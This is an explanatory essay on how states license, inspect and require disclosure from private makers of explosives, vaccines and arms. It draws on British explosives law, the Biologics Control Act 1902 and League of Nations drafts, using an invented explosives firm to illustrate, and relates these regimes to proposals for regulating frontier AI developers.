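# Licensing and publication requirements for private manufacturers of dangerous technologies

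## What can a state require of a firm that makes dangerous goods?

Governments let private companies make explosives, weapons, narcotic drugs and vaccines, and run nuclear reactors, subject to conditions. A company may have to register, keep records, allow inspections, or hold a license that officials can revoke. These conditions have different names in each trade but fall into a few kinds. Most concern private manufacture, which means production by firms that the state does not own.

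A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's disclosure law covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue, according to the National Law Review. In 2026, people compare these companies with makers of older dangerous goods because some no longer think disclosure is enough. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asks for compulsory testing modeled on aviation in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a bill in Congress that would require developers to hold a federal permit.

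Tarnside, a firm invented here to illustrate the terms, makes blasting explosives, the cartridges that quarries load into drilled holes to break rock. Its main works is in the north of England and it has a smaller plant in Nevada, so real laws in both countries apply to it. In Britain, it must comply with *The Explosives Regulations 2014*, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, largely administers. In the United States, it must comply with federal rules that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) enforces.

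### Registration, returns and publication

Registration requires a firm to tell the state who it is and what it makes, but does not let the state choose whether to admit it. The firm sends in a form, an official files it, and production continues. This gives the government a list of firms, without which inspectors would not know where to go. Under the US rule for arms makers, which FindLaw reprints, registration is "primarily a means to provide the U.S. Government with necessary information" about who is in the business. It confers no export rights, but a firm generally must register before it can get an export licence. Firms that make articles only for experiment or research need not register unless they want to export. Britain also used to have registration for some explosives. HSE's guidance page *Explosives Regulations 2014* lists the merging of registrations into the licensing system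 among that year's main changes.

A return is a report that a firm must file with the state, whether or not the public can see it, while a record is written and kept by the firm. Tarnside's Nevada plant keeps many records and files few returns. *Records and Reports*, in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, requires the plant to record each day's production by the close of the next business day, with the date, identification marks, quantity and type. For each sale to another licence holder, it must record the buyer's licence number. These records and the result of the yearly stock count stay on the premises for five years. But when the plant opens, moves to another region or closes, or when an ATF director demands it in writing, Tarnside must do a special count and send the original to the agency. It must also mail ATF a form for every sale to a holder of a limited permit,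 which covers purchases within one state.

An agency that receives returns can find a problem it did not already suspect, for example by comparing a seller's form with a buyer's inventory and noticing that half a tonne is missing. If firms only keep records, the agency needs a reason to go and look. But records cost the state almost nothing until it needs them, and the British rules rely heavily on them. Tarnside must put a unique identification on each cartridge or smallest pack before it leaves the works, keep a record of where each one went for ten years after it was used, sold on or destroyed, and give the authorities the name of someone who can supply that information at any time. The police can then trace a stray cartridge through the recorded names and addresses. The exception is losses, which Tarnside must report to the police at once, and also to HSE if they happen at a site that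 HSE licenses.

A publication requirement obliges the firm or the state to make specified information public. Reports to the public differ from reports to the state mainly in who can act on them. An official can prosecute or order a change, while a neighbour can object, sue, vote or move house. Tarnside must meet such a requirement when it applies to manufacture at a new site in England. Within 28 days of sending its application to the local council, it must put a notice in a local newspaper, and it must take reasonable steps to inform everyone who lives or does business in a zone around the building. The zone's radius is twice the largest safety distance that the law requires there. Anyone may then inspect the application and the draft licence.

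The draft licence lists the places where explosives may be kept and the maximum amount at each. The public can therefore learn how much Tarnside may hold, but only the authorities receive the record of what it holds today and which quarries took delivery last week. This division seems right, because thieves could use a full public return to find explosives to steal.

### Inspection

These requirements depend on the firm keeping truthful records. US law prohibits knowingly false entries, but someone has to discover them. Inspection is the examination of premises, books or products by officials or people they appoint. ATF officers may enter the Nevada plant to examine any record the rules require, and Tarnside must make those records available at all reasonable times. ATF's *Compliance Guidelines*, a checklist for firms to use on themselves, gives an idea of what a visit involves. It covers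 whether the firm has corrected violations from the last inspection, told the agency about changes to its magazines (the buildings where it stores explosives), and reported new employees who handle explosives.

The government can learn from an inspection what a firm left out of its reports. Inspections may also improve those reports, since a manager who expects a visit has a reason to keep accurate records. But inspectors usually arrive after production has begun, and they can find only what they know how to recognise. An op-ed in the *Los Angeles Times*, *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), argues that review by people who lack that knowledge can be worse than no review, and praises the US nuclear industry for having its own experts inspect one another's plants. The writer sits on an advisory board of the institute that runs that system, so the praise calls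 for some caution. The warning is sound even without that example, because a careless inspection leaves a firm with a clean report that other people will rely on.

### Licences

A licence is a permission that a firm must hold before it begins an activity. The state can refuse, limit or withdraw it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that compares their policies, calls licensing a "go or don't go" process and contrasts it with inspection and enforcement, which typically come later. A licence differs from weaker requirements mainly in timing. Tarnside must wait for a licence before it starts mixing explosives, but under any weaker requirement it could start while the state was still reading its paperwork.

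A state can attach a licence to four different things, and British explosives law happens to have something for each.

A state can require the firm itself to hold a licence. Tarnside needs an explosives certificate from the police before it can store blasting explosives. The police must be satisfied that the firm has a good reason to acquire them, that it will take precautions against theft, and that no director or company secretary has certain past convictions or prison sentences. The certificate lasts at most five years.

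A licence can also apply to a particular site. HSE licenses the manufacture, specifies where in the works it may take place, and must refuse a licence if the local council does not assent. The council may consider only health and safety, and it must hold a public hearing unless nobody objects or the objections are frivolous or immaterial. If the council misses its deadlines, HSE can ask in writing for an answer, and a further 28 days without a reply count as assent.

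Before selling or using a new explosive, Tarnside must put it through a conformity assessment to show that it meets the essential safety requirements. This is not strictly a licence for the product. A few products face stricter rules. Nobody may make plastic explosive without a detection agent in it, and mixtures of chlorates with sulphur or phosphorus for fireworks and similar uses need HSE's approval.

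Finally, a state can regulate each transfer. Before cartridges leave the factory for a quarry, the quarry must get HSE's approval, and the lorry must carry the approval document or a certified copy.

The separation matters because a firm can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, an honest, competent company may want to build next to a school, or a well-sited factory may sell to a thief. Tarnside's decisions therefore affect different permissions. If it appoints a director with an explosives conviction, the police must revoke its certificate. If it wants to make cartridges in a new shed, it needs HSE to vary the site licence. A new recipe requires another conformity assessment, and before supplying a new customer, Tarnside must usually check that the customer has its own certificate and transfer approval.

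A licensing system can limit officials' discretion. HSE must grant the licence unless it judges the site unsuitable or the applicant unfit, and it must warn Tarnside before refusing, allow it 28 days to reply, and give written reasons. It could not refuse on the ground that the country already has enough explosives makers. It can later revoke the licence if the site becomes unsuitable or if it learns that the firm is unfit. Tarnside must then move its stock to another licensed site or arrange for its disposal.

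Licences are expensive, and governments may use them too readily. The OECD's *Licensing and Permitting* recommends them only where the possible harm is significant and irreversible and the state cannot regulate the activity effectively after it has begun. Otherwise, it argues, they keep out new firms, delay investment and stifle innovation. It also says governments sometimes require licences out of a general fear of risk, or to collect information or revenue. Requiring firms to register or file a return would collect the information at much less cost. Explosives manufacture easily meets the OECD's test, since penalties imposed after an explosion cannot undo the harm. The test is harder to apply to goods whose harm is uncertain or slow to appear.

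### Limits on quantity, and state monopoly

A licence can limit how much dangerous material a firm keeps in stock. Every British explosives licence must specify the maximum amount that may be present at any one time in each place it covers. Fitness tests and inspections mostly make an accident less likely, while a stock limit makes the worst possible accident smaller, even if regulators misjudged the firm. In most cases the law also requires a minimum distance between an explosives building and inhabited buildings nearby. According to HSE's *Safety requirements*, the permitted quantity must be reduced if someone builds within that distance, so Tarnside could lose part of its capacity because of a new housing estate, through no fault of its own. The limit does not apply to yearly output, so a firm that ships quickly can still make a great deal. To limit the total amount in circulation, a government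 would have to cap production or sales, which would interfere much more with the business.

The most forceful option is a state monopoly, in which the state makes the goods itself and bars everyone else. Tarnside would close, or its works would become a government factory. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls for state ownership of AI companies. A monopoly ends private sales, and the government no longer needs the company to file returns, because it owns the books. But the manufacturer no longer has an outside supervisor. Under the British rules, for example, most of the licensing provisions do not apply to explosives sites under the defence minister's control, provided they follow a safety scheme that the minister has approved, with separation distances or measures of an equivalent standard. For the purpose of keeping the register, the defence minister is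 both "licensing authority" and "licensee" at those sites.

### Technical questions

Someone must also decide what counts as an explosive. An authority can refer such technical questions to a specialist committee, a standing or temporary body of experts that either gives advice or makes the decision. British law takes much of its definition of "explosive" from a United Nations classification that began with such a body, the UN Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods. The details can determine who needs a licence. For example, a quarry may mix ammonium nitrate with fuel oil for immediate use without a manufacturing licence, so long as a named laboratory test shows that the mixture is not "cap-sensitive".

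A minister cannot use public opinion to determine which goods should require a licence. Tarnside's chemists probably could determine this, but Tarnside sells a competing product and would gain if its customers needed a licence to mix their own. A committee can draw on the chemists' knowledge without leaving the decision to any one firm's chemists. Its classifications are seldom purely technical in their effects, because they also determine which firms must comply.

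### Why regulate private makers, and why keep them?

There are four usual reasons for singling out private firms. They earn money from each sale, so they have a motive to sell more than is wise or to sell to buyers they should doubt. They also have a motive to lobby for orders and against rules. Their mistakes partly harm outsiders, such as people living near the factory, who don't share the profit. And they keep their processes secret, because a process is worth less if rivals can copy it.

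In Article 8 of the League of Nations' founding treaty of 1919, members agreed that the private manufacture of arms was "open to grave objections" (quoted in a paper in *File 1355/1917 Pt 5 'Arms Traffic Convention'*). In 1926, a minister insisted in the British Parliament that a League report on the subject had only tabulated other people's objections without judging their force (Hansard, 1926).

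The last two reasons also apply to state factories. An explosion at a government arsenal can destroy a village, and the arsenal has military secrets to keep as well as technical ones. Only profit and the lobbying that goes with it are specific to private makers, and even state factories have managers and workers who want orders. The list therefore supports regulating everyone who makes dangerous goods, and gives less reason than it appears to for singling out private makers.

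The case for keeping private makers is mostly that they provide things a state would otherwise have to pay for or go without. Tarnside sells to quarries in peacetime, so in a war the government could use its plant and trained staff without having maintained them beforehand. Competing firms also have more reason than a sole producer to look for safer or cheaper products. Private makers can also supply countries with no factories of their own. Article 8 required the League's Council to take account of members that could not make the arms they needed, and if every producing state had closed its private makers, those countries would have had to ask a foreign government for each shipment.

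## How did the licensing of dangerous manufacture begin?

Tarnside's site licence goes back to a British Act of 1875. Parliament had begun to regulate alkali works in 1863, but it used a numerical limit and inspectors instead of a licence. The United States began to license makers of vaccines and antitoxins in 1902.

### Acid gas and the Alkali Act 1863

Alkali makers used the Leblanc process to turn salt into sodium carbonate, a raw material for glass. The first stage gave off hydrochloric acid gas. *The Control of Alkali Pollution in St. Helens, 1862-1890* (Hawes, 1995) describes how the gas blighted vegetation and lowered land values around the Lancashire town, until Lord Derby and other landowners obtained a House of Lords inquiry in 1862. Landowners could already sue, but suing was expensive, and because so many works stood close together, each firm could argue that nobody could tell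 its fumes from its neighbours'.

The Alkali Act 1863 required every alkali works to condense at least 95% of its hydrochloric acid gas. Manufacturers had drafted controls with Lord Derby before the inquiry met, and the trade had agreed to that figure. They also had reason to fear the courts. In January 1863 a county court awarded £11 to a farmer whose crops a copper smelter had ruined, and the judge thought that a victim could recover the full sum from any one of fifty polluters. A higher court later rejected that rule, but it stood while the bill was going through Parliament. In return for their help, the alkali makers also wanted exemption from other nuisance laws. They were less keen on supervision, and David Gamble, the leading alkali maker in St Helens, found inspection objectionable even though he had taken part in the deal with Derby.

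The government appointed a chemist, Robert Angus Smith, as inspector, and he and his sub-inspectors began work in March 1864. In May 1865 Derby told the Lords about Smith's first report, and Hansard records the figures. When inspection began, an escape of 16% was very common and some works lost 40%. By February 1865 every works met the limit, and the average escape was 1.28%.

Derby also told the House that the weekly escape had fallen from 4,000 tons to 43. But the 4,000 tons was the weight of the liquid acid that 1,000 tons of gas would make, while the 43 tons was gas. Counting only gas, the escape fell from 1,000 tons to 43, or about 96%. Smith had to estimate the 1,000 tons because nobody had measured the gas before him. Even if the real figure was half that, the fall was over 90%.

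Compliance was quick partly because it was cheap. The owner of one large works had been paying £150 a year in damages, and spent £300 on the alterations that brought it within the Act. Other works needed the acid to make chlorine. Effective condensers already existed, but few makers knew about them, and some who thought themselves blameless learned from the inspectors that they were releasing several times the legal limit. Most of the fall in acid gas still seems due to the Act, rather than to changes the firms would soon have made anyway. They had been paying damages for years, and most still did not know how much gas they were losing. The court scare may have made them more willing to cooperate, but they could learn the size of their losses only by measuring them.

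Smith reported to Parliament every year. His first report listed the escape from each of 64 works. Of these, 33 released 0.1% or less and five released 4%. Members could compare the works but may not have known which firms ran them, because Derby quoted the figures without naming the firms and did not say whether the list named them. A prosecution did identify the firm. Smith preferred persuasion, but his department brought its first two cases within about three years, both against St Helens works.

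The Act did much less about other pollution, and in one respect made it worse. Manufacturers poured much of the condensed acid into the Sankey Brook, where it mixed with drainage from huge heaps of alkali waste and produced hydrogen sulphide that people could smell up to eight miles from the stream. In 1877 the manufacturers agreed to stop, but by 1880 the town's tests showed that the acid was back to its old level. A new Act in 1881 made it an offence to let the two wastes mix, but inspectors could seldom prove whose waste was draining from decades-old heaps. Smith wrote to the manufacturers in 1882 urging them to recover the sulphur, but he got no satisfactory answer and died soon afterwards.

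St Helens was much cleaner by 1890, but Hawes attributes a good part of this to the decline of the Leblanc process as it lost its market to the rival Solvay process. Smith's limit outlasted that decline. The *Alkali, &c. Works Regulation Act 1906* still contained the 95% rule and a ceiling on the concentration of acid in the escaping gas.

I think the difference between the two gases is the most useful part of this case. Inspection worked quickly where officials could measure each works' discharge and the remedy paid for itself, but it had little effect where the remedy was expensive and several firms shared the blame.

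### The Explosives Act 1875

Local magistrates already licensed gunpowder mills and magazines under an earlier law, summarised by Waltham Abbey Royal Gunpowder Mills, and a minister could appoint an inspector. But industry had since adopted nitroglycerine, dynamite and guncotton. According to Hansard, Earl Beauchamp complained when introducing the 1875 bill in the Lords that the old Acts dealt only with gunpowder and similar substances, and left several large groups of explosives without rules for manufacture, storage or transport.

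The Royal Institution's *Causes of accidental explosions in the 19th century* quotes a lecture about an explosion that killed 53 women at a Birmingham ammunition factory. The inquest heard that the women handled powder in sheds with open stoves in the middle. They cooked their dinners on the stoves and shook loose grains from their aprons into the fire. In 1874 a barge carrying five tons of gunpowder and some petroleum blew up on the Regent's Canal in London, killing three people. That explosion helped to bring about the Act, but the process had already started. According to the minister who introduced the bill in the Commons, the previous government had already been considering the subject, and most of the bill came from a committee's report.

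The *Explosives Act, 1875*, which Ireland inherited and which survives in the Irish Statute Book, required applicants to write the first draft of their own licence and send it to the Home Secretary with a scale plan. The draft for a gunpowder factory had to state the distances to be kept from other buildings, the process to be used in each part of the works, and the maximum amount of explosive and number of workers allowed in each building.

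If the Home Secretary approved the draft, the applicant took it to the local authority and advertised a public hearing at least a month ahead. Anyone could object, but an objector whose complaint the authority thought frivolous had to pay the resulting costs. The authority could agree, agree on conditions, or refuse. An applicant who lost could appeal to the Home Secretary, who could grant the licence anyway. A council's objection counts for more today, because HSE must refuse a licence if the council does not assent. Ireland kept the Victorian arrangement for much longer. In 2005 a minister told the Irish parliament about the same hearing and appeal (Oireachtas, 2005).

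A licence took effect only after the Home Secretary had confirmed that the factory was sufficiently complete and matched the licence. After that, any material enlargement needed an amending licence. Breaking the terms could cost £50 for a first offence and £100 for later ones, plus £50 for each day the breach continued. Making explosives without any licence could cost £100 a day. Existing factories could carry on without a new licence, which presumably made the bill easier to pass and left some badly placed factories where they were.

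The Act set lenient rules for small firework makers. They applied to the local authority, which had to grant a licence if their plans complied with national rules and could charge no more than five shillings for it.

A factory could make only the explosives its licence covered, but it could try out a similar new one on a small scale, and not for sale, if it notified the Home Secretary as soon as it had made some. Going further required official permission, and the Home Secretary decided what particulars the application must contain. Importers of dynamite or guncotton needed a licence, which could set conditions on composition and quality. The government could ban any explosive it judged too dangerous without going back to Parliament. These sections prescribe no test, so officials could change their methods as the chemistry changed.

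Factory owners had to report every explosion or fire to the Home Secretary at once, even one that hurt nobody. Occupiers of premises registered only for keeping explosives had to report one only if it killed or injured someone. The inspectors could therefore learn from near misses in factories, where most of the danger lay. The inspectors also had to report annually, and the government laid their report before both Houses of Parliament. This duty lasted a long time, and the Northern Ireland Office's *Report of Her Majesty's Inspectors of Explosives for Northern Ireland 2004* (2005) still cites the section that imposed it.

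Unlike Smith's table of alkali works, the reports on particular explosions certainly named firms. The Working Class Movement Library's *Reports on explosions* catalogues a volume that includes inquiries from 1882 into Nobel's Explosives Company at Ardeer and the Potentite Company near Liverpool, each with the company in its title. *Explosion of Gunpowder on Registered Premises No. 3359, at Marple, near Stockport* (Lloyd, 1902) named James Lee and Sons on its cover, and the public could order the report through any bookseller.

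It is hard to establish whether all this saved lives. The Evening Post's *Accidents Avoided* (1923), a cable report from London in a New Zealand newspaper, announced the first year without a fatal accident in any factory under the Act, though eleven people were injured in those factories. In the same year, illegal manufacture and work outside the Act caused 52 deaths and 373 injuries. The comparison proves little, because the report does not give the number of people at work on either side, and illegal makers probably also differed from licensed firms in skill and equipment. Factories under the Act also took nearly half a century to reach a year without a death.

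A comparison with the years before 1875 is even weaker. The Act created this duty to report accidents, so a rise in the count afterwards could just mean that more accidents were reported. Historians of the gunpowder mills at Waltham Abbey also have few early written records.

The better argument for the Act is that its rules addressed the dangers that made explosions so deadly. The Birmingham explosion killed so many because there were fires in sheds where women were handling powder. The Act required gunpowder factories to keep fire out of such buildings, and a new factory's licence limited both the powder and the number of workers in each. These rules must have made some disasters smaller, though I do not think anyone can say by how much.

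### Vaccines, antitoxins and the Biologics Control Act 1902

The accident that led to the American law happened in a public laboratory. Diphtheria antitoxin, a serum from horses' blood, neutralised the poison that made the disease fatal. In 1901 the St Louis health department was making its own, with a part-time bacteriologist helped by a janitor. One of its horses, called Jim, had given over 30 quarts of antitoxin before he caught tetanus. Some of his serum should have been thrown away, but according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), two officials allowed it to be distributed. The laboratory had run out of older stock, and it sent the serum out under an earlier date without first testing it on guinea pigs, and thirteen children died.

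That autumn children in New Jersey also died of tetanus after smallpox vaccination. The local health board found no contaminated vaccine and blamed infected wounds, but almost all the vaccine had come from one commercial firm, and suspicion remained. In Chicago, parents refused antitoxin for their children, and diphtheria deaths rose by a third in November.

Commercial makers risked losing sales, and cities and states might also respond by making all their own vaccine, as Massachusetts was already moving to do. The larger firms therefore wanted federal licensing, and Congress, though generally hostile to regulation, passed the bill within three months, without hearings or a floor debate.

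The Act barred the sale across state lines of any "virus, therapeutic serum, toxin, antitoxin, or analogous product" unless it came from an establishment with a current federal licence. Each label had to carry the licence number and an expiry date. A licence covered only specified products, so a firm licensed to make antitoxin could not add a vaccine under the same licence. Later U.S. Public Health Service regulations required both an inspection of the establishment and a laboratory examination of its products before a licence could be reissued. Inspectors could enter at any reasonable hour without warning the firm.

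Besides making visits, the Service bought licensed products on the open market and tested them for purity and strength, under the first regulations in 1903. If a product failed, the Service could suspend the maker's licence after fifteen days and revoke it after sixty unless the maker had put the problem right. From 1919, if a firm would not recall a bad batch, the Service could publish the batch numbers. During the First World War it also began asking makers of three difficult serums to hold back each batch until its laboratory had cleared it, and by 1932 this applied to every product. This was close to licensing each batch as well as the factory, though government lawyers later doubted that the Service had the power to require it.

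Small makers fared worse under this system than small firework makers had under the British one. Since the 1870s, local doctors had set up many "vaccine farms" to grow smallpox vaccine on calves. In the first round of inspections, officials visited ten plants and refused licences to four. Two of those four corrected their faults and passed a second visit. Several other makers closed rather than face inspection. Eight American establishments eventually received licences.

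Some of the firms that closed were probably dangerous, while others may only have been unable to afford the improvements. The biggest makers did not mind the closures. Parke-Davis of Detroit, one of the first commercial producers of antitoxin, wrote to the Service within weeks to ask for strict rules. Such rules would both increase public confidence and reduce competition, so it is hard to tell which motive lay behind the request.

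The licence was also good advertising, which Congress had not planned. It put a government number on the label, and the Act did not clearly let officials refuse a product merely because it was useless. One early applicant sold a "serum" of urea and mercury as a cure for "blood poison". The Service turned it down on the ground that the firm bought its ingredients and so did not make a biological product. For years afterwards, officials read the Act narrowly to keep the government's number off worthless medicines.

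Commercial smallpox vaccine became much cleaner within a few years of the Act. Tests shortly before it had found immense numbers of bacteria in the vaccine. Arms too sore to work with, once a common result of vaccination, also became unusual. These accounts come mostly from the officials who ran the scheme, but they fit what one would expect, since weak plants had closed and, from 1906, makers had to test every batch of smallpox vaccine for contamination. I think the law deserves much of the credit for that improvement. The gains in strength and consistency owe more to the officials, who devised a standard antitoxin at the request of manufacturers and pharmacists, though the Act had not clearly told them to. Still, the risk of losing a licence gave firms good reason to cooperate.

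The Act did not deal with the laboratory that had caused the scandal. St Louis made antitoxin for its own residents and did not need to sell it across a state line, so the city could have gone on making antitoxin without a federal licence.

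## Why did the League of Nations fail to license private arms makers?

Parliament and Congress could each license a dangerous trade by passing a law, but the members of the League of Nations tried to license arms makers by treaty, which required agreement among rival governments that were also the arms makers' main customers. In Article 8 of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty, the members recorded their "grave objections" to private arms manufacture and told the League's Council to advise on preventing its "evil effects". The article neither defines those effects nor requires any member to license its arms makers.

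### The charges against arms firms

In 1921 the Temporary Mixed Commission, a League body of civilians and military officers that studied disarmament, drew up a list of objections to private manufacture. According to the list, arms firms had:

- fomented war scares and urged their own countries to arm
- tried to bribe officials at home and abroad
- spread false reports about other countries' military and naval programmes, to stimulate spending
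- tried to influence public opinion by controlling newspapers
- formed international rings that played one country off against another
- formed international trusts that raised the price of arms

In 1933, Denmark, France, Poland and Spain quoted all but the first of these when they argued for abolishing private manufacture. Their argument appears in the League of Nations' *Progress Report to the General Commission* (1933).

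Many people mistook the list of objections for the Commission's own findings. In 1934 a British MP asked the foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, to have the League publish the names of the firm and the officials in the bribery charge. Simon replied that he could find no reference in the report to any evidence (Hansard 1934). He blamed a pamphlet called *The Secret International*, which had printed the objections as conclusions and left out the opposing arguments. The Commission had set out both sides and decided that it could neither recommend abolition nor advise on particular controls. The minister who corrected the same mistake in 1926 had added that Britain had no reason to act on its own, since a League committee was already preparing a draft convention (Hansard 1926).

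Simon's answer settles what the Commission concluded, but the charges could still have been true. Some first-hand testimony came from Latvia's government, which reported in answer to a League inquiry in 1926 that firms had encouraged competition between neighbouring states to get orders, sold it outdated weapons through dishonest advertising and then offered better ones, and acted together to keep prices high for small buyers. As a customer, Latvia had an interest in lower prices, and its statement names no firms. But it was describing its own purchases, which makes its statement better evidence than an anonymous list.

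### Waiting for other treaties

The League had hoped to control the international arms trade through the Convention of Saint-Germain, signed in 1919. By 1922 ten states had ratified or joined it, none of them a major arms producer. Britain would ratify once all the other principal powers were willing, and France and Japan took a similar position. That July the United States, which had signed, refused to ratify. The Temporary Mixed Commission thought the arms trade and private manufacture had to be dealt with together, so it concluded that it could make no progress on either until the Americans said how they would cooperate (League of Nations, *Report of the Temporary Mixed Commission for the Reduction of Armaments*, 1923). The Council wrote to Washington in May 1923 to ask, and an American diplomat attended the Commission's meeting the following February.

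*File 1355/1917 Pt 5 'Arms Traffic Convention.'* contains the principles the Commission agreed on in July 1924 for a convention on private manufacture. A majority did not pursue abolishing private manufacture because the League had asked for a convention on control. They also wanted each government to supervise its own makers under common principles, without international supervision. This control was meant to stop unauthorised manufacture and prevent corrupt practices when states bought weapons, one of the complaints of 1921. Governments would remain free to buy from private or state factories.

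The Commission needed a list of the goods to control, so it asked the Permanent Advisory Commission, the League's body of military, naval and air officers, to provide one. The officers had told the Council in 1922 that technical difficulties ruled out a complete list of material designed only for war. This time they listed the arms built for fighting on land, at sea or in the air, whatever machine carried them. The list therefore covered the guns on an aeroplane but did not settle whether the aeroplane itself was a weapon, and delegates were still arguing about aircraft eleven years later.

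A conference in Geneva adopted a new convention on the arms trade in 1925, but it never came into force. According to the minutes in the League of Nations' *Note by the President of the Conference* (1934), Aubert, a French delegate, later blamed the convention's failure to reduce the inequality between countries that made arms and countries that did not, or between private and government factories. He said the 1929 draft on manufacture had the same weakness. If a treaty requires countries to publish only their arms trade, an importing country's purchases become public, while a country with its own factories can arm in secret.

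The Council appointed a special commission in December 1926 to write the companion treaty on private manufacture. Its first session ran from 14 March to 25 April 1927, according to the U.S. State Department's *Meeting of the Special Commission for the Preparation of a Draft Convention*. The commission's 1929 draft covered licences to manufacture and the publication of those licences, but not of individual orders. The public would have learned which firms could make machine-guns, but not how many they were making or for whom.

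By then the draft was held up by the lack of a general disarmament agreement. Arthur Henderson, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament in March 1930 that it would be difficult to accept the draft until governments reached one (Hansard, 1930). They were not close to doing so. The draft disarmament convention of December 1930, printed in the League of Nations' *Conference Documents, Volume I* (1932), would have limited the weapons of land forces only by capping what governments spent on them. A proposal to limit the weapons directly had tied, nine votes to nine with seven abstentions. The drafters left the details of the spending cap to a committee of budget experts.

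### Should private manufacture be legal at all?

The Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932. The United States took part although it was not a League member. The conference's committee on arms manufacture and trade sent governments a questionnaire and received forty replies. In February 1933 the committee paused to consider whether private manufacture should continue.

Denmark, France, Poland and Spain wanted to abolish private arms manufacture. They argued that a private company needs a return on its capital, so an arms company needs rising demand, which it can only get while countries distrust each other. They said abolition need not close the factories, since the state could take them over. They also argued that it would separate arms production from civilian production, making secret manufacture harder. Turkey proposed putting all arms manufacture under international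 control. Persia would accept abolition only if the state factories came under international control too.

The strongest objections to abolishing private manufacture concerned countries without arms factories. Under the Hague Convention, a country at war could buy from private makers in neutral states but not from the neutral states themselves, so abolition could cut off a small country when it most needed arms. The four delegations replied that the Covenant had changed the meaning of neutrality, and that exporting governments already controlled what their private firms could sell abroad. The second reply was better, but it also weakens their case. If governments already decided where the arms went, taking over the factories would change less than the four delegations hoped, and would not by itself reveal to neighbouring countries what the factories were making.

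The committee voted by a majority to ask the General Commission, the conference's main committee, to decide on both abolition and international control. By June, six delegations, including those of Britain, Germany and the United States, had said that they also needed decisions on civil aircraft, publicity, supervision and limits on quantities. They expected no difficulty in drafting the articles once they had these decisions. Denmark, France, Poland, Spain and Turkey had submitted six more questions. The committee had not studied a memorandum comparing arms with narcotic drugs, which the League was already regulating with more success.

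According to League of Nations minutes from July 1934, Komarnicki, the Polish delegate who wrote the committee's reports, recalled that the committee had been unable to draft anything without agreement on the main principles. Germany had meanwhile left the conference in October 1933.

### The draft of July 1934

The Americans revived the work in May 1934 by offering to help devise an international system for regulating arms manufacture, and on 15 June they circulated a one-page plan. The committee put off the question of abolition and on 2 July adopted nine draft articles, lettered A to I, which treated state and private factories alike.

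Under Article A of the draft, a government would take full responsibility for arms made and traded on its territory, including rifles that a private company made and sold abroad. Article B would require the government to pass laws for strict inspection and supervision. Article C would require it to forbid any weapon that the wider disarmament treaty banned, and to keep its own purchases within that treaty's limits. Those limits did not exist yet, so the drafters left blanks for them.

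Article D would require the company to get a licence from its government before making rifles, and it would need another licence to export them. Under Article E, the manufacturing licence would give the manufacturer's name and address or, for a firm, its head office and main works, and list the kinds of arms it could make. The licence would last for a number of years that the committee had yet to choose, and the government could renew it. It would oblige the company to tell its government at once about every order it received.

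Under Article F, the government would then pass this information to a Permanent Disarmament Commission, an international body that the treaty was to set up. The government would send a copy of the licence, a list of orders, a copy of each export licence some days before the rifles left, and a yearly statement of everything made, imported and exported. State arsenals would have to report their orders too. The Commission would publish all of it as soon as possible.

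Article G would have required governments to carry out their large replacement programmes in stages and announce the yearly instalments in advance. Articles H and I provided for "permanent and automatic" inspection under the Commission, to check that what factories made and traded matched the reports. Under a footnote, inspectors could not examine matters such as manufacturing processes, trade secrets and firms' financial administration.

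The British explosives licences controlled how a factory was laid out and run, whereas this licence mostly served to make firms supply the information that would go to Geneva. That flow of information was the main novelty. Article D contained no test of the maker's fitness and, apart from the limits in Article C, no grounds for refusing a licence. Each government would also be deciding whether to license its own suppliers.

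The purpose had also changed since the 1920s, and the delegates mainly hoped to detect preparations for war. None of the nine articles dealt with bribery or the control of newspapers, though publishing orders might have made it harder for a salesman to frighten one country with invented stories about its neighbour's programme. In 1935 Sweden, Spain, Denmark and Switzerland proposed that governments license arms sales agents, who were well placed to offer bribes, but the proposal never got into the main text.

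A Polish delegate welcomed the July draft as the first text the committee had accepted unanimously, apart from some general reservations. Those reservations were significant. Japan's delegate would only forward the text to Tokyo, and Britain's delegate said that approving it did not commit his government. Italy and Germany were not among the twenty states on the committee. The Swiss delegate praised the draft but warned that reporting orders could encourage commercial espionage.

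### What the experts could settle

In November 1934 the Americans expanded the nine articles into a full draft convention. The committee worked on it from February to April 1935 and passed many of the hard questions to smaller groups.

A technical committee on categories had to decide which arms the treaty covered. It met for a little over a week in March and made real progress, according to the League of Nations' *Conference Documents, Volume III* (1936). It sorted arms into five categories and set some exact limits, such as a weight of 630 grammes to separate lighter pistols from heavier ones. It also distinguished military aircraft from civil ones by their design and equipment. Canada had wanted the treaty to cover both, but it accepted the distinction because the experts agreed it was workable.

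The experts could not agree on what the categories were for. They put aircraft engines in the same category as civil aircraft, and makers in that category would not need a licence. France would not accept this unless licensing also covered engines and other essential parts for military aircraft, and it refused to treat the list as final until governments had fixed the rules for each category. The Soviet Union, Poland and Czechoslovakia wanted to add equipment and substances for chemical warfare. Most of the committee refused, because another group of experts had decided in 1932 that nobody could draw up a list of materials used only for chemical warfare. The Soviet Union also wanted to include explosives in general. Under that proposal, Tarnside's blasting cartridges would have needed an export permit, and its government would have reported their manufacture to Geneva.

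The Temporary Mixed Commission explained in 1923 that countries kept their military accounts too differently for easy comparison. In 1935 the technical committee on defence spending worked out which figures could be used to check one another. Spending on new warships closely matched the figures in naval budgets, and returns for land weapons would give useful cross-checks. Aircraft spending was much harder to check, because the arms categories mixed military and civil aircraft.

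Britain wanted to publish the total value of all arms that a country produced, including those its private firms made for foreign buyers, and offered this as the simple alternative to reporting orders. The budget experts replied that they could deal only with government spending, so they could not examine how a government would find the value of arms made for other buyers. By the end of the session, nobody had shown how to collect that information.

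Britain and Italy objected to an article calling arms manufacture a matter of "public international order", because its legal consequences were hard to foresee. The lawyers replaced it with narrower wording that made each state fully responsible for the supervision needed to produce regular and accurate returns. Every delegation could accept this, though some only if the disputed phrase went into the preamble, which the committee put off writing. Another group, on arms passing through third countries, sent the problem back to governments because several delegates had no instructions and no customs experts.

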